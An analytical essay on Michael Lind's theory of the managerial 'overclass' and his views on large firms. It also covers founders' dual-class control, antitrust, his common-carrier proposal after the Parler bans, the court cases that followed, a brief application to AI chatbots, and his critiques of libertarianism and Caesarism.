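# Michael Lind on the political power of technology companies and their founders

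## Lind's theory of class, and whether technology founders fit it

Michael Lind (born 1962) is an American writer and a professor at the University of Texas at Austin whose main subject is the relation between social class and political power. He began his career on the right, working at the Heritage Foundation and as executive editor of *The National Interest*. In 1992 he broke with the Republican Party because, as Samuel Hammond recounts in *The Return of Class Conflict* (2020), he thought it was enabling the nationalist commentator Pat Buchanan. *The Next American Nation* (1995) brought the word "overclass" into political debate, and in *Up from Conservatism* (1996) he attacked his former allies. He co-founded the think tank New America in 1999 and left it in 2017. His later books include *Big Is Beautiful* (2018), a defence of large firms written with the economist Robert Atkinson; *The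 New Class War* (2020); and *Hell to Pay* (2023), on low wages. He has been a columnist for Tablet and also writes for Compact, UnHerd and Commonplace. He discusses technology companies as part of a wider claim that large private firms hold power that should be accountable to the public.

### From Burnham's managers to the overclass

Lind first made the argument of *The New Class War* in a 2017 American Affairs essay of the same title. He starts from James Burnham, an American follower of Trotsky who later helped launch the conservative magazine National Review. Burnham took up a finding by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who in 1932 described large corporations with many small, changing shareholders. No shareholder could direct such a firm, so its salaried executives did. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control.

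In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham argued that power in a society belongs to whoever controls the means of production, even if others legally own them, and that executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers now had that control. He classed the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and New Deal America as three variants of one managerial order. Lind accepts Burnham's sociology but not his predictions. In a later essay on Burnham for Tablet, he points out that Burnham expected Germany and Japan to win the war.

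Lind calls the present-day version of this class the "overclass". It consists of the university-credentialed managers and professionals who dominate government, the economy and culture. The people who run large corporations and public agencies form its core. Most of them live on salaries or fees, though some have fortunes of their own. The boundary of the class is less clear. When the book came out, Lind told Aaron Sibarium of *The American Interest* that the high-school-educated working class makes up about two-thirds of the population, which leaves about a third for the overclass. Three years earlier he had counted many graduates of low-ranked colleges as workers and defined the overclass by professional and graduate degrees, which limits it to ten or fifteen per cent of the population at most. Under either definition, membership passes mostly from parent to child.

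This class can rule without conspiring. Companies influence politicians through campaign finance and charities through donations. Executives, civil servants and nonprofit leaders went to similar universities and think alike, and those at the top move between sectors, as when diplomats become investment bankers or generals join corporate boards. Lind concludes that the public, private and nonprofit sectors have no separate elites that could check one another. The check has to come from outside the elite, through what the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called countervailing power, the organised strength of groups such as trade unions.

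Such a check existed for about thirty years after 1945. Governments had needed industrial peace to fight the Second World War, so they brokered bargains between employers and unions, and the Cold War sustained these bargains. West Germany put union representatives on company boards, and American carmakers and their unions negotiated the "Treaty of Detroit". Working-class people also had some say over culture through churches and over government through local party machines.

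Employers began to escape this arrangement in the 1970s, and did so faster after the Cold War. In Lind's account they did it mainly through arbitrage, which means profiting from differences between jurisdictions. A firm that moves a factory to a low-wage country and installs the same machines gets no more output per worker, but it pays less of the proceeds in wages. Lind's main example is Apple. He cites an estimate from MIT's *Technology Review* that making every iPhone component and assembling the phone in the United States would add at most $100 to the cost. Apple also recorded about €16 billion of profit in Ireland, of which only €50 million was taxable there, according to the European Commission. Unions, congregations and party machines shrank over the same decades. Lind calls the order that followed technocratic neoliberalism, in which experts and markets replaced bargaining among organised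 classes.

On this view, Brexit, Donald Trump's election in 2016 and the yellow-vest protests in France were revolts by people who had lost their organisations. Lind shares much of their grievance but doesn't expect the revolts to achieve much. He writes in the book that populism is "a symptom of a sick body politic, not a cure", a line quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *The Prophet of Re-Alignment*. The sickness is oligarchy, or rule by a few, and Lind usually identifies those few as the overclass as a whole.

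Lind's doubts about populism as a cure are practical. Demagogues channel anger well, but they have few experts, so they fill posts with cronies and relatives. The establishment keeps the money, the expertise and the media, and it nearly always wins. Lind takes his precedents from Latin America and the old American South, where most populists gave up or sold out. Huey Long of Louisiana stayed independent by taking a cut of state employees' pay, which he kept in a locked "deduct box". Ross Perot and Trump could stay independent because they were billionaires. Lind instead proposes democratic pluralism, in which organised workers, local communities and religious bodies would share power with elites.

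### The founder who keeps control

Apple suits Burnham's theory well, since a hired chief executive runs it and no founder controls it, but Meta does not. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) that founders have kept control of most of the dominant American technology platforms, partly through dual-class share structures. A company with this structure issues two kinds of share with the same claim on its profits, but one kind carries extra votes, and the founder keeps it.

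In a hypothetical company with 100 million shares, the founder holds 12 million with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 88 million with one vote each. The founder has 120 million votes to the investors' 88 million. The company then sells new one-vote shares to raise money.

| Stage | Founder's shares | Other shares | Founder's equity | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market flotation | 12 million | 88 million | 12% | 57.7% |
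| 20 million new shares | 12 million | 108 million | 10% | 52.6% |
| 12 million more | 12 million | 120 million | 9.1% | 50% |

With one vote per share, the founder would have started with 12 per cent of the vote and depended on other shareholders' goodwill. With *k* votes per share, he has a majority as long as he holds more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity, which is one-eleventh at ten votes per share and one twenty-first at twenty.

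Lawyers designed the structure for closely held businesses, such as publishers, that wanted access to the capital markets. Companies used it in the 1980s to fend off hostile takeovers, and technology start-ups adopted it around the turn of the century. Google and Facebook both did. Palantir, the data-analysis company, went further by giving its three founders a third class of stock that guarantees them 49.99 per cent of the votes. This is a majority in practice, because if the founders vote together, they win whenever at least one in a thousand of the other votes goes uncast.

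None of this contradicts Berle and Means. An outside shareholder in Meta has as little say as any they described, and ownership and control are about as separate as they can be. But Burnham's further inference, that scattered ownership leads to rule by a salaried class, fails. Microsoft's directors can dismiss Satya Nadella, its hired chief executive, but a founder with most of the votes elects the directors who would have to dismiss him.

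Lind could answer that founders are managers who happen to be rich, since his definition allows for managers with independent fortunes. That would keep them in the overclass but overlook the power some of them hold as owners. He told Sibarium that it is "kind of a legal fiction" to call shareholders the owners of a corporation, because shareholding is so dispersed. That reason does not apply where one man holds most of the votes, since his power comes from his shares.

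### A class or a handful of men

Cohen defines oligarchy more narrowly than Lind does. She follows the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, for whom oligarchs are people who use enormous personal fortunes to defend or enlarge their own wealth and position. Every society has elites, but only a society that permits extreme personal wealth has oligarchs. Oligarchs differ from capitalists in using their resources politically, with economic effects, rather than economically, with political effects. Senior civil servants and university presidents belong to Lind's overclass but are not oligarchs under this definition.

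Winters also sorted oligarchies by who holds the means of coercion. In a civil oligarchy, the rich leave coercion to the state and rely on its courts to protect their property. In a sultanistic oligarchy, a single ruler holds the means of coercion and protects the other oligarchs' wealth. Cohen places technology founders between the two. They pay taxes "after a fashion", file corporate disclosures and keep no standing armies. But they run communication networks and cloud services as personal domains, and governments depend on both.

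The law shields founders in several ways besides the voting shares. American corporate officers are generally not personally liable for their companies' torts and civil regulatory violations, and fines on the company seldom affect them personally. One doctrine allows criminal prosecution of senior officers, but prosecutors have rarely used it against digital firms. A federal statute also protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Cohen names two exceptions, one of which may have achieved little. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Mark Zuckerberg to certify Facebook's privacy compliance every quarter, but by 2023 the commission was alleging repeated violations.

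Lind's theory explains the longer history better than founders' voting control does. American unions were losing members decades before Google or Facebook existed, so those companies' share structures cannot account for the decline. His theory can also explain why Apple, which has no controlling founder, moved production abroad and profits to Ireland as readily as a founder-controlled company might have. If founders' voting rights were the only problem, companies without controlling founders should behave differently, but there is little sign that they do on labour and tax.

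Cohen's theory better explains sudden changes that depend on one person. Jeff Bezos told the opinion staff of *The Washington Post*, which he owns, to write in defence of personal liberties and free markets and to leave opposing views to other publishers, and the section's editor resigned. The shared outlook of a tenth or a third of the population cannot explain a decision like that. Lind's idea of a single elite also fits poorly with the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Elon Musk set about cutting the federal civil service in 2025. In Lind's account, Musk and the officials he dismissed belong to one class with one mentality. Cohen sees the episode as an attempt by oligarchs to rebuild the state around their own interests, which at least offers a reason for the conflict between the two sides.

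But Cohen's legal explanation doesn't account for everyone on her list of oligarchs. The list includes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who controls no platform. Apple's founders had diluted their stakes before the company went public, and an independent board controlled OpenAI when she wrote. Cohen concedes that dual-class shares don't guarantee dominance and that some dominant firms don't have them.

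### Where Lind puts billionaires

Lind has written only briefly about the very rich, and not always consistently. In *The Next American Nation* he complained that what people call a class is often "a mere occupational or income category", and gave millionaires as an example; a contributor quoted the passage in the online discussion *Do socialist politics have a future in the United States?*. He is more direct in the American Affairs essay, where he writes that most billionaires come from the upper-middle class and that their descendants tend to return to it within a generation or two. This suggests that he would class a technology founder as an unusually rich member of the overclass whose family will not stay that rich for long.

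Lind does warn that the heirs of today's "IPO billionaires" could form a new aristocracy in a "high-tech Western feudalism" if they become landlords and moneylenders, and that managerial society itself would then give way. Profits from innovation fade as patents lapse, rivals copy and products become commodities, while income from land, finance and natural resources can last indefinitely. Lind therefore worries about the founders' grandchildren, whereas Cohen worries about the founders themselves. Cohen has the stronger case on this point, because a founder who controls a communications network for forty years will have used that power long before his grandchildren return to the professional class.

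Lind sounds closer to her when he talks about current politics. He told Sibarium that the American parties are "shells bought by billionaires". In the Tablet essay he predicted that populist Republicans might come to use "managerial elites" only for left-leaning officials, teachers and journalists, while "remaining silent about their own billionaire corporate backers". This complaint makes sense only if he counts those backers among the managerial elite. But a party that a few rich men can buy is an oligarchy in Winters's sense, and Lind has not said how the buyers relate to the rest of the class.

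### What the reviewers objected to

Critics have doubted the category from the start, though Dissent's *Sins of the Overclass*, a review of the 1995 book, welcomed the new word as a help in defining the country's central problem. In Forbes ASAP's *Overclass Rules* (1995), Virginia Postrel called it "slippery" and saw a campaign behind it to confiscate human capital, the earning power people build through education. Twenty-five years later, the Washington Examiner's *Michael Lind's class war* noted that Lind defines class above all by education, and that Burnham's vocabulary drops away over the course of the book under review. This matters for founders because Bill Gates and Zuckerberg both left Harvard without finishing their degrees. Defining class by credentials would exclude two of the most powerful men in the industry, who would rank near the top if it were defined by control of large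 organisations.

*The Managerial Elite*, a review in Patheos, asks why Trump lost the popular vote in 2016 if a third of the country dominates the rest. Trump won a plurality in 2024, but about half the voters still chose someone else, and on Lind's narrower count of the overclass, most of those people must be working-class. Lind came closest to an answer when he told Sibarium that most social science on the Trump vote is worthless because it looks for a single cause in a society divided by race as well as class. That point is sensible, but it also weakens the claim that the election was a class revolt.

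From the right, a reviewer in Chronicles complained that Lind adds nothing to Burnham and never names Samuel Francis, the white nationalist writer whom the magazine considers Burnham's greatest disciple. Lind later wrote about Francis in Tablet, though not in reply to the review. He recalled a lunch around 1988 at which Francis said of Mexican immigrants, "They are not our race!", and wrote that he had nothing more to do with Francis after that. Lind also pointed out that Burnham had influenced his work since 1995.

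Gregor Baszak liked much of Lind's book, but his review, *Away in a Manager* (2020), was the most damaging. He observed that in Lind's story the ruling class first grants the postwar bargain, then cancels it, and must now grant another out of fear, while the workers do nothing but frighten it. Baszak added that Lind mourns the old mass organisations but is "coy" about who would rebuild them. He also argued that the postwar order Lind admires produced the managers whose unchecked power Lind deplores.

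Lind addressed some of these criticisms in his interview with Sibarium, although he was not answering Baszak. He accepts that every modern society will have a managerial elite and wants only to force concessions from it, so the managers' postwar origin is not a problem for his argument. He largely agrees with Baszak about agency. He said that elites share power when they fear revolt or foreign rivals, and that weak, disorganised workers seldom make them fear revolt. American union membership rose sharply during the Second World War because the Roosevelt administration ordered firms to come to terms with unions. Lind said little about who would found the new organisations, beyond advising people to join a local group. He called himself "very pessimistic" and expected the United States to become like Brazil and Mexico unless a sustained international rivalry frightened its managers into a truce.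 In his view, those two countries stayed oligarchic because they never had a major war.

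## Large firms, private gatekeepers and how to regulate them

Lind wants concessions from the people who run large firms, but he does not want the firms to be smaller. Critics of technology companies often complain that the companies are too big, so they can overcharge customers, hold down wages and keep rivals out. The same critics often also complain that the companies decide who may speak or trade, because people and businesses cannot manage without them. Lind rejects the first complaint but shares the second, and he would limit the companies' freedom to turn people away.

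### The economic case for size

Lind made the case for large firms in *Big Is Beautiful* (Atkinson and Lind, 2018), which he wrote with Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They argue that Americans wrongly credit small business with most of the country's new jobs and inventions. They regard the idea that democracy depends on self-employed citizens as a relic of Thomas Jefferson's hopes for an agrarian society.

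The belief that small firms create most new jobs owes much to David Birch, an MIT researcher. In 1979 he reported that firms with fewer than 100 employees had created over 80 per cent of new jobs between 1969 and 1976. Atkinson and Lind note in *Debunking the Myth of Small Business Job Creation* that Birch later called this a "silly number", and that an economist who tried to replicate his work got 56 per cent for a later period. Small firms also destroy many jobs when they fail. The paper cites an estimate that only one in 43 start-ups employs anyone besides its founder after ten years, and that those that do have nine employees on average.

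ITIF's *Reality Check* (2021) collects evidence on pay and productivity, some of it from the book. Workers in firms with more than 500 employees earn 38 per cent more than workers in firms with fewer than 100. According to a 1978 article, which cannot cover internet companies, the four largest firms in an industry were on average 37 per cent more productive than the rest and paid production workers 17 per cent more. Many small businesses are exempt from the federal laws on family leave and employment discrimination, so workers could lose legal rights if many small employers replaced a large one.

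Atkinson and Lind credit the technology revolution to well-funded corporate laboratories more than to college dropouts in garages. *Small Need Not Be Good* (2019), a post on the blog Socialism Or Your Money Back, quotes this passage from their book and gives their main evidence, a study in which Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger found that large firms spend more on research than small ones and get more innovation for each dollar. The book also uses Galbraith's argument that a firm needs some monopoly profit to pay for research that its rivals may copy.

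The authors therefore want policy to be "size neutral", which would end the tax breaks and exemptions that small firms enjoy. They oppose break-ups because smaller firms would lose the advantages of scale and American industry would lose ground to foreign competitors. They accept that large firms commit abuses. According to Auerback's summary of their position in *Antitrust Size Isn't Everything* (2019), the government should prevent particular abuses without restricting firms' size.

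Stacy Mitchell, who co-directs the Institute for Local Self-Reliance and is one of the book's targets, disputed its figures in *The Truth About Big Business* (Washington Monthly, 2018). The book put the wage gap between large and small firms at 54 per cent. Mitchell replied that the data covered single workplaces, so a branch of the clothing chain Gap counted as a small business. With the right data, she wrote, the gap is much narrower, and it disappears for workers in the bottom half of the income distribution. ITIF's later figure of 38 per cent fits her claim that the gap is narrower. Her claim about lower-income workers is harder to settle, because ITIF also cites retail research that found the largest stores paid high-school-educated workers 26 per cent more than the smallest.

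*Big is Beautiful* (Decker 2019), an economist's review that shares the book's title, is more favourable. Decker agrees that larger firms are more productive on average. He also doubts that growing concentration has harmed consumers, since the gap between prices and costs has widened most in sectors where concentration rose least. But he objects that Atkinson and Lind compare large firms with small ones when they should also look at young ones. Once economists account for a firm's age, its size does not predict job growth, and young firms create a disproportionate share of jobs. Atkinson and Lind know this research and answer that most young firms fail or stay tiny, but Decker suggests that those failures may be worth accepting to get the next Google.

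Decker also found the book's policies less neutral than they were described to be. It recommends subsidies to help large American corporations compete with state-backed foreign ones. Its plan to end exemptions would also cost small firms more relative to their size, because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to the firm. Since 2000, fewer high-technology firms have started up and fewer young firms have grown quickly. The evidence in *Big Is Beautiful* shows that protecting small shops is a poor reason to break up a large company, but it gives much less support to protecting Google or Amazon from future competitors.

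### What antitrust advocates want

The antitrust case concerns political power as well as wages and productivity. In *The Problem of Bigness*, Lamoreaux (2019) argues that Americans have always feared both high prices and the political dangers of large firms. The worry also exists on the right. In *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative*, written while he was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, Meador argues that conservatives should not ignore the accumulation of private power.

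The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, agrees with Lind more than *Big Is Beautiful* would suggest. Its 2020 paper *The Big Tech Extortion Racket* starts with the railway and the telegraph, networks that nobody could usefully split into pieces. A railway could ruin one shipper by charging him more than his competitor. Americans dealt with this by extending an old rule for ferries, stagecoaches and inns, which had to serve all customers at the same price and in the order they arrived. The institute considers the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which applied the rule to railways, in many respects more important than the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Lind uses much the same history to argue for the same remedy.

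Mitchell complained that the book portrayed Barry Lynn of Open Markets as wanting everyone to be a farmer or shopkeeper. In her account, Lynn would regulate networks in the public interest, accept a few competing firms and strong unions in industries that need scale, and decentralise only sectors such as banking, retail and farming.

The two sides do disagree about ownership. Teachout (2025), in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, describes an Open Markets report on cloud computing, the renting out of storage and processing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the market. According to the report, they charge customers different amounts for the same service and make it hard to switch providers. Open Markets wants equal access and regulated prices, as supporters of common carriage do, but it also wants the three companies to sell off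 their interests. Teachout argues that a company has a conflict of interest when it owns the infrastructure and also runs services on it.

The antitrust advocates have the better argument on this point, because Lind's remedy leaves this conflict in place. A cloud company that had to accept every customer could still give its own products lower prices or faster support, and a regulator would have to catch it. An owner with no competing products would have little reason to put its customers at a disadvantage.

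Lind's position is stronger on lobbying. The Cornell law professor Hovenkamp (2026) argues that less concentrated markets would probably not reduce firms' political influence, because companies have a constitutional right to pool their advocacy and even small ones can do so through trade associations. But breaking up a company could weaken it as a gatekeeper. Someone banned by one of three rival networks could join the other two, even if the three lobbied together effectively.

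### Parler and Lind's proposal

Lind set out his remedy for gatekeeping in January 2021. After Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January, Twitter banned Trump, and many of his followers left for Parler, a smaller network popular on the right. WORLD's *Tech companies crack down on Trump, supporters* reported that Google suspended Parler from its app store that Friday and that Apple threatened to do the same unless Parler policed posts that might incite violence. Apple soon removed it too. Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the site at midnight on Sunday, and a judge later refused to order Amazon to resume hosting Parler.

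In *America's New Corporate Tyranny*, Lind (2021) asks the reader to imagine someone who offends the families who run a thinly populated county in 1950. The police stay polite and the courts stay open, but the only newspaper refuses his advertisements, the only bank calls in his mortgage, the only garage won't repair his car, and no employer will hire him. Lind concludes that "private power is power, no less than government power". He writes that Amazon is now the general store, Google the newspaper, and a few banks and card companies the bank. He argues that Americans live under a political constitution that works reasonably well and a "corporate constitution" that is lawless.

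Lind cares less about social media than most people who wrote about that week. He calls a Twitter ban a nuisance and points out that only about a fifth of Americans used the site. He worries more that a bank could refuse an account, an insurer cover or a bookseller a book because of someone's opinions. He overstated the damage to Parler, which he said Apple and Amazon had "destroyed". Internet Governance Project's *The Parler Case* (2021) predicted that the site would return online, and it did in February with a new host. The article described initial shock at the speed and coordination of the removals but went on to call the charge of private censorship overstated.

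Lind traces the companies' freedom to privileges that older industries never had. For years many states exempted online sales from the taxes that shops had to collect. Federal law also shields the companies from claims over users' posts, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. He wants to return to the principle of *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1870s Supreme Court case about grain warehouses that local farmers depended on. The Court held that government may regulate private property that its owner devotes to a public use.

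Lind proposes that platforms where the public posts opinions or videos without prior approval become publishers, liable for libel and obscenity as magazines are. He names Twitter, Parler, YouTube and Facebook. All other large technology firms would become either common carriers, like railways, or public accommodations, like hotels and restaurants. Both must accept paying customers, with narrow exceptions.

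Lind expects the platforms in the first group to close or become conventional media companies whose lawyers check everything before publication, and he welcomes this. Twitter could then openly reject conservatives, as a left-wing magazine does, and the right could run its own outlets.

The plan would therefore have done little for the people whose treatment prompted it, since no banned user would have got an account back. Parler could have kept its host, but it could no longer have let just anyone post. Mind Matters' *Prof* (2021), a sympathetic summary, predicted much more competition among platforms. That seems unlikely, because lawyers and editors are expensive and Facebook could pay for them more easily than Parler could. Decker found the same problem of fixed costs in *Big Is Beautiful*.

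### Cloud hosting, recommendations and spam

The economist Kling quoted the proposal on his blog and said it needed more detail. The older American law of liability helps explain his examples. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog at Reason, divides those who communicate other people's words into three categories.

| Category | Example | Liability for others' words | May refuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
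| Publisher | Magazine | Yes | Yes |
| Distributor | Bookshop | Usually only after notice | Yes |
| Conduit | Telephone company | Generally none | No |

Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, as if they were only conduits, but also lets them refuse content as a publisher can. Lind would remove the liability protection from some companies and the freedom to refuse content from others.

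Amazon's cloud is the easiest case. Kling reads Lind as saying that Amazon Web Services and Apple could not exclude Parler, while Parler would be responsible for what appeared on its site. That division is workable because a web host doesn't normally choose what its customers say. But even a carrier may refuse some things. Amazon's defenders would say that it dropped Parler over threats of violence, not conservative views, and somebody has to decide whether that was the reason. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, shows in a history that carriers and utilities have always faced conflicts between serving people and excluding them. The law had to settle who could cut off a customer, for what reasons and by what procedure, questions that Lind leaves to his "narrow exceptions".

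YouTube is a harder case. If Kling ran it, he would want it to be a common carrier, hosting everything and leaving legal responsibility to the people who upload videos. It would then have to leave recommendations to other companies, because choosing what to recommend is a publisher's job. Lind rules this out in his article by naming YouTube as a publisher. Kling's division is better because it is based on what a service does and keeps a place for people without an editor's approval. However, the separate recommendation companies would be liable as publishers for every video they promoted, so they might recommend only safe material from large producers.

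*From Private Bads to Public Goods*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, blames targeted advertising for much of the harm that platforms do and proposes public utility regulation to change that incentive. This would be another way to deal with recommendations, without requiring a court or a company to judge individual videos.

Kling ends by asking whether a spam filter makes Gmail a publisher. Under Lind's scheme it probably would not, because email is private correspondence and Lind's publishers display material to the public. Gmail would then be a carrier and would have to justify hiding some of the mail. The obvious justification is that recipients want the filter and can look in the spam folder. That would fail if Google used the filter to hide messages that recipients wanted, so the law would need a rule about who controls it. Amazon is also hard to classify.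 Its shop would be a public accommodation, but the public posts opinions there in customer reviews, and Lind's text does not settle whether these would make Amazon a publisher too.

### A chatbot as a test

Lind's article appeared before ChatGPT, and applying his categories to an AI chatbot is an inference, not a view he has stated. At first, the chatbot's company seems to be the clearest example of a publisher, because the chatbot's words come from the company's own system, whereas YouTube can say that somebody else made a video. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, so it may not protect the chatbot's company even without a change in the law.

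But nobody can check millions of chatbot answers, each written on request for one reader, the way a magazine's lawyer can check an article before publication. Strict liability for every false statement about a person might leave only chatbots that refuse to discuss living people. The distributor's rule, under which liability begins with notice, would suit chatbots better. A company could correct a libel once the victim reported it, although it might struggle to stop the system from repeating the claim in other words.

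Common carriage also fits chatbots only in part. It makes sense to bar a company from refusing an account because of the customer's politics, especially when other businesses build their products on its model. But the chatbot should not have to fulfil every lawful request, because the company would then be writing the material and not just carrying it. The best adaptation of Lind's scheme would give the company a carrier's duty over who gets access and some form of publisher's liability for what the system writes.

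That does not settle what to do about the chatbot's opinions. Lind accepts platforms being as partisan as magazines because readers can choose another magazine. If only a few companies can afford to build the best models, readers have less choice, and the companies keep much of the power that worried him in the imaginary county. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that the large technology firms are using their computing power, data and distribution to dominate AI as well.

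### The courts

In April 2021, less than three months after Lind's article, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas discussed the same two legal categories, common carriers and public accommodations. He did so in a separate opinion in a case about Trump's practice of blocking critics on Twitter, which had become moot when Trump left office. ProMarket reports that Thomas said so few private parties had never before controlled so much speech. Brookings' *Justice Thomas sends a message on social media regulation* explains that his main point was that courts might uphold a law that put social media platforms in either category and limited their power to remove posts for their political viewpoint.

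Thomas would consider requiring companies like Twitter to carry everyone, which is nearly the reverse of Lind's plan to hold them responsible for everything they carry. Florida and Texas followed Thomas's approach in 2021 with laws restricting what large platforms could remove. Florida's law said that platforms should be "treated similarly to common carriers", as quoted in *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers* (Bhagwat, 2022). Bhagwat also thought it odd for a judge to intrude so openly into politics.

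Opponents of these laws argue that common carrier rules do not suit platforms. The think tank TechFreedom (2023), one of those opponents, wrote in a submission on a Tennessee bill that a common carrier transports people or goods without discriminating among customers, while a social media company offers its own form of expression. Courts have held that broadcasters and cable operators are not common carriers, although both transmit other people's programmes. The category is also unclear. The federal communications statute circularly defines a common carrier as someone "engaged as a common carrier for hire", and Reid (2024) calls the whole body of law incoherent.

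The Supreme Court considered the Florida and Texas laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws covered, so the Court sent both cases back without a final ruling. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed such as Facebook's, and that Texas could not override those choices merely to get a better balance of views. The Court did not decide whether platforms are common carriers or how the laws would apply to other services. One of its examples was Gmail's filtering of incoming messages, which Kling had also used.

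*Moody* is a serious obstacle to Thomas's approach but a smaller one to Lind's. Lind does not ask Facebook to carry anyone's posts, and the Court's comparison of feeds with newspapers supports his view that such companies resemble publishers. Congress could repeal Section 230, though the First Amendment would still limit libel claims. His carrier rule would apply mainly to services such as cloud hosting and payments, whose providers have a weaker claim to be expressing themselves. App stores and search engines are less clear cases because they rank and select. For chatbots, it is unclear whether a human being has made any expressive choice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised that question about platforms that let an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

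As of 2026, the Supreme Court has not settled whether a platform can be a common carrier, and disputes over access have spread to AI agents, programs that act for a user. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, describes a lawsuit in which Amazon seeks to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agents off its website. If Amazon were a public accommodation, as Lind proposes, it could not turn away a paying customer without good reason. Courts applying the old law of inns and shops never had to decide whether a business must also admit software that a customer sends to do the shopping.

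## Lind against the libertarian and authoritarian right

Lind's rules for gatekeepers would need politicians willing to restrict private owners, and many people who share his anger at technology companies vote Republican. In 2016 Donald Trump promised to turn the Republicans into a workers' party within ten years. Lind wrote in Compact in August 2023 that this could not happen while so many of the party's donors and writers believed that genes determine the differences between classes and races. In other essays he attacked libertarianism and Caesarism, the belief that one strong ruler should override failing democratic institutions. He published all of these essays before technology founders allied themselves with Trump in 2024.

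### Libertarianism

In June 2013 Lind asked in Salon, an online magazine, why none of the world's nearly 200 countries is libertarian. He meant a country with minimal government, free trade, open borders and decriminalised drugs, and without a welfare state or public schools. The essay, which the Breakthrough Institute also published as *The Failure of Libertarianism*, is about libertarians in general rather than any individual.

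Lind objects that libertarians cannot name a country run on their principles. Social democrats can name Sweden, and Western communists could once name the Soviet Union, though its failure then counted against them. Lind asks why the lack of any libertarian country should not discredit libertarianism too. Libertarians can point to separate policies they like, such as Chile's private pensions. Lind replies that theorists can combine policies from different places, while a real country has to manage defence, policing and poverty at once.

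Lind also dismisses rankings of economic freedom. The top five in the Heritage Foundation's list were then Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland, which in his view rely on larger countries for security and markets. Mauritius ranked above the United States, although about 11 of every 1,000 babies died there, against 5.9 in America. This comparison is weak because Mauritius is much poorer, which could explain the difference.

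Jonah Goldberg replied in National Review that time travel is also a failure by Lind's standard. He had a point, since a critic in 1800 could have used the same standard to argue against votes for women. Law & Liberty's *Michael Lind on The Question Libertarians Just Can’t Answer* offered a simpler explanation, that most people vote against economic liberty because they misunderstand economics. The philosopher Roderick Long thought that libertarianism would benefit ordinary people but threaten the elites who control countries. C4SS's *The Question Michael Lind Just Won’t Answer* endorsed his answer from the libertarian left.

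Long's answer should have interested Lind, who also thinks elites block what would help most people. But in *Libertarians' Weak Grasp of History*, Lind called his critics a "tiny but noisy" sect that owed its place in public debate to money from corporations and the Koch brothers, two industrialists who funded libertarian causes. He could have said that his own ideal passes the test, because by his account workers shared power with elites for thirty years after 1945. His question leaves libertarians with something to prove, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

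Ten years later, in Compact's *Libertarians’ Big Lie on Wages* (May 2023), Lind disputed a more specific claim by Tim Worstall, a fellow of the Adam Smith Institute in London. Worstall had argued in 2014 that higher wages for low-paid workers raise prices mainly for other low-paid people, because they buy what those workers produce. Lind checked this against the most common low-wage jobs in Texas. Personal-care aides there earned about $27,000 a year, compared with about $39,000 for the median worker. Many of the aides' clients were middle-class or rich, and few maids could afford to hire a maid themselves. Only fast food seemed to fit Worstall's description.

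In Cafe Hayek's *Michael Lind Slays A Minimum-Wage Straw Man* (2023), the economist Donald Boudreaux replied that Lind had picked a single old column and that most studies find minimum wages harm many low-skilled workers. Lind is right about who pays the higher prices, but his essay does not address workers who lose their jobs when wages rise. He came closer to an answer in a later column on farm labour, where he welcomed machines that replace low-paid workers and said "good riddance" to employers who cannot pay a living wage.

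### Caesarism

Lind published two essays against Caesarism in Compact in 2023, *Caesarism Won't Save Us* in February and *The Silly Dream of an American Bonaparte* in December. In the second, he argues against the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that most legal limits on a president's control of federal agencies are unconstitutional. He also attacks the slogan RAGE, for "retire all government employees". The slogan comes from Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger with admirers in Silicon Valley, but Lind names neither him nor any founder. The politicians Lind discusses are presidents, chiefly Trump.

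Lind begins with the political scientist Harold Lasswell's rule that anyone designing a constitution should assume their worst enemies will be in power. Republicans had won only three of the eight presidential elections since 1992 but had usually controlled at least one house of Congress, so a stronger presidency would mostly have helped Democrats. Trump's win in 2024 made it four of nine, but Lasswell's rule still holds because no party can be sure of keeping the White House.

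Lind also denies that one man can speak for the nation. A large country contains many classes, regions and religions with different interests, and he thinks only a legislature can represent them all. He would reject the idea even for Napoleon III, who claimed 97 per cent of the vote in his 1852 referendum, let alone for Trump, who got 46.1 per cent in 2016.

Lind's legal argument is based on a clause in the Constitution that lets the president require written opinions from the heads of departments. The clause would have been unnecessary if "executive power" already included full control of the departments. Lind also relies on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. Unlike his argument about representation, this part of his case holds only as long as the Court upholds the precedent.

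He also warns that no president could master every regulation, so appointees would draft the decrees, perhaps with business lobbyists, and the president might sign them unread. Lind wrote this more than a year before Musk, a large federal contractor, began cutting federal agencies through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Applying the warning to Musk is an inference, but the warning fits him better than anything Lind wrote about libertarians.

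### The belief in a genetic elite

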